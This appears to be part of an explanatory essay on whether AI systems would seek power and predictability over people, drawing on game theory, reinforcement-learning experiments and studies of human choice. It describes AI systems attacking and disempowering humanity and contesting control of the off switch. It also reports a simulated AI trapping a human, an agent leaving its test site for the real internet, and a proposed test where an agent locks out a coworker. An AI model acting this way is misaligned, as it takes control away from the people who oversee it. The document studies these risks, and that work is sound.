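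Sotala claims that agents will simplify their surroundings, but he notes that an AI system that handled complexity better than its competitors would have a reason to maintain or increase it. It might also complicate only the parts of a plan that an opponent could otherwise predict and block. A commenter on his post added examples from other conflicts, including encryption, buried treasure and the ink that squid squirt at predators.

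An AI system's attitude to disorder could therefore change as it became more capable. While it expected to lose a conflict with people, it might welcome a crisis that made the outcome less certain. Once it expected to win, it would prefer calm, unless it was much better than people at dealing with the crisis. This assumes that the system cares only about winning. An agent that valued each point of the margin equally would be indifferent to the margin's standard deviation.

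### Making people predictable through contracts and law

An AI system that wants to know what people will do may be able to make an agreement with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They propose these rights to protect people, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

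Salib and Goldstein begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AI systems can each attack the other side, meaning try to disempower it permanently, or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had. Salib and Goldstein think current law encourages this conflict, because companies own their AI systems and may shut down or retrain any that have the wrong goals.

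They doubt that a right not to be switched off would solve the problem. Such a right only transfers value from people to AI systems, so the more generous it is, the more people would gain by breaking their promise later. But a contract to exchange goods or services leaves both sides better off. For example, people could provide computing power in return for a cancer cure.

The contracts also have to be small enough for a court to enforce. If the two sides signed a single treaty promising never to destroy each other and one side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. Many small trades would give each side a growing stake in peace, and a court could handle each breach. If a supplier could gain $50 by failing to deliver but would owe $80 in damages, the buyer could expect delivery without knowing anything about the supplier's character. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI,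 Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states.

Even with trade, peace is the better choice for each side only if it expects the other to stay peaceful. Suppose peace also brings future trade worth T to each side, and let q be the chance that the other side does not attack. Keeping the peace is worth (3,000 + T)q, while attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). The table shows how high q must be for peace to be worth more than attacking.

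| Value of future trade | Smallest chance of the other side staying peaceful |
|---|---|
| 0 | Attacking is always better |
| 2,500 | 67% |
| 4,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 11% |

Trade worth 200 a year would be worth 4,000 in total to an agent that valued each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. The more the two sides can gain from trade, the less sure each has to be that the other won't attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that was certain of an attack would still strike too, to get 1,000 instead of nothing.

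Crozier writes that two centuries ago, armies and mills relied on drill and harsh coercion to make people's behavior regular enough to plan around. He argues that modern organizations can tolerate more deviation, partly because they understand human behavior better and can predict it more easily. This is a broad historical comparison, and he did not measure it. If he is right, an agent that became better at predicting people would have less need to constrain them.

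He also describes how problems go uncorrected in an organization that tries to make behavior too regular. The people who see the problems have no authority to fix them, because people farther away make the decisions. Errors build up until a crisis forces change on the whole organization at once, so long periods of stability alternate with short upheavals. An AI system that imposed rigid rules on people might find them easy to predict from day to day, but it would have to expect occasional upheavals that were much harder to predict.

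### Contracts with a far stronger party

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power, with wide margins on both sides. People can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

In their example, peace gives the two sides 6,000 in total. If an AI system could win without damage or risk, it would get the whole 6,000 by attacking, so trade would have to be worth more than 3,000 to keep it peaceful. It would also have no reason to fear a lawsuit, because no court could collect damages from it.

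Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to offer even if AI systems become better at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can produce 100 units of research or inspect 10 machines, while a person can produce 1 unit or inspect 1 machine. Each machine the person inspects frees the AI system to produce 10 more units of research. If it gives the person 5 of those units for each inspection, both gain.

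This shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they own. In the example, the AI system gains 5 units an hour from the trade. If the energy that supports the person could run another copy of the system that produced 20 units an hour, the original system would gain more by taking the energy. Only effective property law or some concern for people would stop it from doing so.

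Expected changes in power can cause conflict even before they happen. If people expect AI systems to become much stronger than humans soon, they may attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian's explanation of the war between Athens and Sparta. They think mutually beneficial trade avoids it, but this depends on people expecting the trade to continue after AI systems become stronger. If people saw only a 20% chance of that, trade worth 4,000 would not keep them peaceful, but trade worth 10,000 would.

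Contracts are therefore a good alternative to removal for AI systems that people could still harm or that still need something from people. Contracts would do little to restrain a system that was far stronger than people and needed nothing from them. But such a system would also have less reason to remove people for being unpredictable, because little they did could affect its plans. The greater danger would be that it wanted their resources.

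### When one agent's power reduces another's

An agent can gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend is certain to get any toppings they suggest, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

This works only because nobody insists. If one friend demanded olives and another demanded a pizza without them, they could not both succeed. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous (one agent's gain is another's loss). An agent can get the outcome it wants only if the others cannot prevent it.

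In matching pennies, the players are complete rivals, since one wins whenever the other loses. If both toss fair coins, each wins half the time. If one learns to guess the other's move correctly 70% of the time, its chance of winning rises to 70% and the other's falls to 30%. By contrast, two people who each control only their own lamp are not rivals, even if they disagree about how bright a room should be.

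Most relationships between people fall in between. The sociologist Emerson held that one party depends on another when the other's actions help it reach its goals, and that dependence in social relationships is usually mutual. A baker and a miller each have some power over the other, because either could refuse to trade. Both can gain if the miller builds a better mill, but if the miller buys every other mill in the region, the miller gains power at the baker's expense.

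Gallow makes a similar point about AI systems. If power is the ability to achieve one's own ends, then what counts as power depends on those ends, and there is no general reason to think that any power an AI system gains must be lost by humanity. A system that wanted to calculate digits of π on its own computers could become much better at it without limiting what people could do. But a system that sought near-absolute power over everything that happens would have to leave people unable to resist it, unless they would always give way.

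Control over the off switch is rivalrous whatever the system's final goal is, because a system that people can turn off whenever they choose cannot guarantee that it will keep running. The conflict disappears only if the system would accept being turned off or people would never want to turn it off. Tarsney leaves the more general question of when agents with unknown goals would have reason to disempower others to future work.

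## What experiments with artificial agents and people show

Calculations about random goals can show what would be useful to an agent, but not what real agents learn to do. Some researchers have trained agents to seek predictable environments and watched whether the agents took control of their surroundings. Others have measured how much control an agent has, or let people choose between more and less control.

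### Agents rewarded for familiar surroundings

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward usually reflects a task, such as winning a game. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, instead rewarded agents for being in states they had already met often. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate p(s) of how common each state s has been in the current episode (one play of a game, for example). After each action its reward is

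r = log p(s)

If an episode has been calm 90% of the time and stormy 10%, another calm step earns a reward of log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15, and another stormy step earns log₂ 0.1, or about −3.3. The average of −log p(s) is the entropy of the states the agent visits, so the agent earns more reward by keeping that entropy low.

SMiRL rewards sameness, which is only one way for a world to be predictable, so its goal is stricter than foreseeing events. A clock's hour hand is easy to predict, but it spends only a twelfth of its time at each hour. An agent that recorded only the hour would therefore earn about −3.6 per step from a working clock and close to 0 from a stopped one.

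In Tetris, the player must keep completing rows to stop the blocks from piling up and ending the game. The SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, even though its reward did not include the score. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In two shooting games it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents that Berseth and colleagues rewarded for novelty made ever more varied piles of blocks and jumped off the cliff.

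An agent needs skill to keep things the same only if they would otherwise change. Berseth and colleagues therefore compared the entropy of the states each agent reached with the entropy of those reached by acting at random.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent, compared with random play | SMiRL agent, compared with random play |
|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (shooting game) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
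| Berzerk (Atari game) | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In the first two games, a random player creates about as much disorder as an agent that seeks disorder, and the SMiRL agent has to work to prevent it. In Berzerk, a random player already stays fairly close to familiar states, so a SMiRL agent has much less to learn. Comparing these games comes close to varying the randomness of the world, but they also differ in their rules and in what the player can do, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of randomness.

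In another test, enemies chased the agent through a maze with one safe room, and the doors moved between episodes. The SMiRL reward alone did not make the agent explore enough to find the room. With an extra reward for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise at first for much less later. So even an agent trained to minimize surprise can have reason to make its near future less certain to gain control.

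What an agent finds familiar also depends on the record it starts with. When Berseth and colleagues filled an agent's record with pictures of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent tried to build that pattern. A designer who chooses an agent's expectations can therefore use a reward for predictability to make it pursue a different goal.

These experiments show that an agent whose goal is predictability can learn to control its surroundings, but not that an agent with another goal, such as power, would come to seek predictability. The study's best evidence for the latter is the Tetris agent trained only on the penalty for losing. It must have kept its board fairly orderly too, but players lose at Tetris when the board gets too disorderly.

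Berseth and colleagues also added the SMiRL reward to ordinary task rewards. Agents then learned faster to walk and to survive in a shooting game, and they fell and died less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the same method to an agent that influences energy use. With a weight of about 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, energy use became steadier. Stability appears to help with some tasks, but in both studies the researchers built the preference for it into the reward.

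### The dark-room problem

An agent whose only goal is to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, empty room, where everything it saw would be familiar, and control nothing outside. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Information is Power*, using a simple world where one room is empty and the other contains moving particles, which the agent can freeze by tagging them. The larger version of this world is 15 × 15 squares with five particles, and the agent sees only the 5 × 5 patch around it. A SMiRL (surprise-minimizing) agent that treated this patch as the whole world often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

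Rhinehart and colleagues therefore gave each agent a learned model of the whole world, including the parts out of sight, and based its reward on its beliefs. A particle can then affect the reward even when the agent can't see it. They tried several such rewards, which favor quite different behavior.

Suppose a single particle jumps at random among eight places at every step. The agent can hide, keep the particle in view, or freeze it. The reward formulas give the following rewards, in bits per step, once the agent has settled into one of these behaviors.

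| What the agent is after | Hiding | Watching | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sights (SMiRL) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Certainty about the current state | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| New information about the state | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Familiar beliefs | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| A belief close to its average belief | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The row for certainty is the most relevant to people. An agent whose only goal is to know where the particle is has no reason to freeze it, as long as it can keep watching. But an agent with a narrow view cannot watch five particles at once, so freezing them is a good way to know where they all are. An AI system that needed only to predict people might likewise have more reason to restrict them if it could not observe them well.

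Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in the two-room world and in two others. In one, the agent shares a room with a bouncing box that it can lock in place or pin against a wall. In the other, monsters approach a player who can only turn and shoot. They tested each reward on 150 episodes, 50 from each of three training runs.

The agent that sought new information found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In the shooting game, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in view. The agent that sought certainty shot monsters in that game, but fewer than the agent that sought familiar beliefs. So seeking to learn about a moving object and seeking to keep it still led to different behavior, even though both agents had the same kind of world model.

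Two rewards gave the most control across the three worlds. One was the paper's main method, listed last in the table. The other was the sum of the rewards for familiar beliefs and new information, which in the example makes watching as good as freezing. In the world with the box, the agent trained on this sum tended to pin the box against a wall without locking it, so the box kept bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that this movement kept supplying new information.

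The success of their main reward is harder to explain. It is

r = −Σ q(z) log [q(z)/q̄(z)]

where q(z) is the agent's current belief that the world is in state z, and q̄(z) is its average belief over the episode so far. The reward is highest when the two match. They match when a particle stays frozen, but also when the agent hides and remains equally unsure where the particle is. In theory, then, this reward has a dark room of its own. The trained agents left it anyway, perhaps because their guesses about unseen particles kept shifting, so the result may depend on the details of the learned model as well as on the reward.

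Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent like theirs, deployed without safeguards, might learn to trap or destroy the living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. They add that several such robots would probably try to disable one another. The reader who asked Gallow about eliminating other agents was worried about the same outcome. The warning is reasonable for agents whose goal is stability, but Gallow's agents have random goals, and the experiment did not include any agents of that kind.

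### Measuring control in language-model agents

Rhinehart and colleagues also tried rewarding control directly, by training one agent to seek high empowerment, which they estimated from the images it saw. The agent did not learn to stop the moving objects, and in two of the worlds it only looked at them somewhat more often than an agent acting at random. Empowerment in its usual form measures control over what the agent will observe, so an agent with a narrow view can ignore much of the world. This result is weak evidence about empowerment-seeking agents in general, because it comes from one way of estimating empowerment in three small worlds.

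More recent work uses empowerment to evaluate language models that act as agents, for instance by browsing websites. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much information an agent's action carries about a later state, but did not reward the agents for it. Their "effective" measure uses the actions the agent actually takes, whereas empowerment is defined by the mix of actions that would carry the most information. With the perfect lever, an agent that always selects X has one bit of empowerment, because it could have selected Y, but it scores zero on the effective measure.

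An agent's control is difficult to measure in text because the same state can be described in many different words. Song and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out the real later observation from a set of decoys, with and without being told the agent's action. The more the network improves when given the action, the more control the agent has. In small games where they could also calculate control directly, the network's estimates ranked states in a similar order to the calculated values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

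An agent scored low when immovable boxes shut it in, higher when it had an open route, and higher still when it could push the boxes. An agent also made less use of the same environment when Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting. Its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid game, and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

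They also made the games harder by adding boxes or disks. The agents then achieved a smaller share of the theoretically possible control and earned lower rewards. This tests complexity rather than randomness, because adding a disk leaves the result of every move just as certain. The result does fit Sotala's claim that complicated surroundings are harder for an agent with limited computation to use. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how today's agents would perform.

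On real tasks, a high score did not always mean useful control. In three of four kinds of web task, agents with higher scores also tended to earn more reward. The fourth kind, shopping, showed no such relationship, possibly because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. One model, Qwen2.5, left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts at tasks on a copy of Reddit. It was failing at the task, but its score rose because it reached many different pages. In a customer-service test, small models made up invalid commands and got back varied error messages, which also looked like control.

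In the experiment most relevant to power-seeking, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site and enter them before it could use the administrator's controls. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True information of this kind can't be negative on average, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate.

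Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains access it should not have, without listing every such action in advance. This seems promising because the valid logins stood out clearly. But the agent had to log in to complete its task, so the experiment is not evidence that it wanted access for its own sake or would have sought more than it needed. The experiment also did not let the agent choose between greater control and a more predictable site.

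In the tests by Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, Qwen3-8B chooses between gambles. It cannot influence the result after choosing, so its choices can show caution about payoffs but not a desire for control.

### An AI that gains by trapping a human

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo ran a series of computer experiments on one agent's control over another. In a 2022 post, also titled *Instrumental convergence*, they placed a simulated human and a simulated AI with unrelated rewards in a 31-square maze. They used a version of Turner and colleagues' POWER measure, which averages how well an agent can do over many random reward functions.

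Harris and Suo first trained the human alone, then fixed its behavior and trained the AI in its presence. They chose this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn much faster than people do. They then calculated both agents' POWER for every arrangement of the two in the maze and checked whether arrangements that were good for one were also good for the other.

| How far ahead the agents look | Correlation if they can share a square | Correlation if they block each other |
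|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so arrangements that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood side by side and blocked each other, which gave them a shared interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI, by contrast, had the most POWER when it was about to be able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly as they raised γ above about 0.9.

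The human's behavior was already fixed, so the AI could learn during training what the human would do for any set of human goals, without trapping the human. Trapping the human was still valuable because it gave the AI control over where the human was. An incentive to restrict someone can therefore remain after the uncertainty about them has gone.

However, the example relies on an unusual feature of random rewards. Each reward belongs to an arrangement of both agents, so the AI's reward depends on the human's position as much as its own. For a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of π, people's positions would matter only if they got in its way. The simulated human also cannot learn to avoid the trap after the AI arrives, which makes it easier to exploit than a real person.

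The experiment tested whether unrelated goals can put two agents' interests in conflict, and in this maze they did, although a high average does not mean that every AI trapped the human. Harris and Suo changed how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could block each other. Neither change made the maze more or less random, so the results don't show whether noise would strengthen or weaken the conflict.

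### People who chose rooms with more control

Experiments on people by the psychologist Mimi Liljeholm and her colleagues separate control from predictability most clearly. Norton and Liljeholm's *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments* (2020) asked participants to imagine gambling in a casino. Each round, a participant chose one of two rooms and then had to play the two slot machines in it for three to five turns. Each machine paid out colored tokens worth varying amounts of money.

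Every machine was equally unpredictable, giving one color 70% of the time and another 30%, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty. In some rooms both machines had the same odds, so it made no difference which one a person played. In others the two machines favored different colors, so a person could usually get the color they wanted by choosing the right machine. The researchers called the measure of this difference between the machines "instrumental divergence". With two machines like these, it equals the room's empowerment.

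| Machines in the room | Uncertainty about the color before choosing a machine (bits) | Uncertainty after choosing a machine (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Different odds | 1.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The first column is for someone who plays each machine half the time. An onlooker would find the room with different odds harder to predict, but the player could predict a chosen machine's result equally well in either room. Someone who prefers the room with different odds therefore can't be choosing it for its predictability.

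Participants may have preferred the room with different odds because it offers more variety, with three colors instead of two. To test this, Norton and Liljeholm let participants choose the machines in some rooms and had a computer alternate between them in others, which produced the same variety but gave participants no control. When both rooms paid the same on average, the 26 participants included in the analysis chose the room with different odds significantly more often if they could play it themselves than if the computer would (p = 0.01). Earlier studies by Liljeholm's group had found the same result.

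The researchers also compared mathematical models of the choices, using a score on which lower is better. When control was at stake, a model that treated control as a kind of reward scored 18.7, and one that included only money scored 22.3. When control was not at stake, the money-only model scored slightly better. Norton and Liljeholm, in *Neural Substrates Mediating the Utility of Instrumental Divergence*, reported a smaller study of the same design with 20 people. When control was at stake, the model that included control again scored better, 19.5 against 21.6, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

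The preference may not show that people value control for its own sake. Token values sometimes changed after a participant entered a room, and only a room whose machines had different odds let the participant respond. Suppose the color that both kinds of machine sometimes give is worth $1. Of the other two colors, one will be worth $2 and the other $1, and each is equally likely to be the $2 color. A person in a room with different odds can always play the better machine and make an average of $1.70 a turn, compared with $1.35 in a room with identical machines.

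Norton and Liljeholm tested a model in which people expected to pick the better-paying machine. It also fitted the choices less well than the model in which people valued control. But they calculated each room's payoff from the last token values the person had seen, which left out any benefit the room might offer if those values changed later. The participants may have wanted control as a hedge against such changes, like Kreps's diner, who prefers a longer menu because she does not know what she will feel like eating. Repeating the experiment with fixed token values would help to settle whether they did.

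Participants also never had the option of giving up some control for a more predictable machine. The experiment therefore shows that people can prefer control when predictability is equal, but not how they would trade one for the other.

### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these comparisons varies an agent's control independently of the predictability of its world. An experiment modeled on Liljeholm's could do this with language-model agents. An agent would choose one of four workspaces, each with two commands that produce files. It would learn what each file was worth only after choosing a workspace, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent could then pick whichever command was better on average.

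| What the two commands do | Uncertainty given the command (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Average value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always produce file A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both produce A or B at random | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One produces A, the other B | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One produces A or B at random, the other C or D | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |

An agent that cared only about the average value of its files would have no preference between the first two workspaces, but would prefer the third to the fourth. An agent that valued predictability for its own sake would prefer the first workspace to the second as well.

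To test whether an agent valued control in itself, the experimenters could add 0.17 to the payment in the first two workspaces and 0.05 in the fourth. All four would then pay about the same on average. An agent that still chose the third and fourth would be choosing control for some reason other than payment.

Another version could test how agents deal with people. In the fourth workspace, a simulated coworker's decisions could replace chance. The agent could either ask which files the coworker was going to choose, and always get a true answer, or lock the coworker out so that each command produced one known file. Either step would raise the average value from 0.62 to 0.67.

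The experimenters would need to vary the story, since a model might ask only because it had learned that asking is polite. They could also make either asking the coworker or locking the coworker out take more effort, and see when the agent switched. If it still locked the coworker out when asking was easier, a need for predictability could not explain why.
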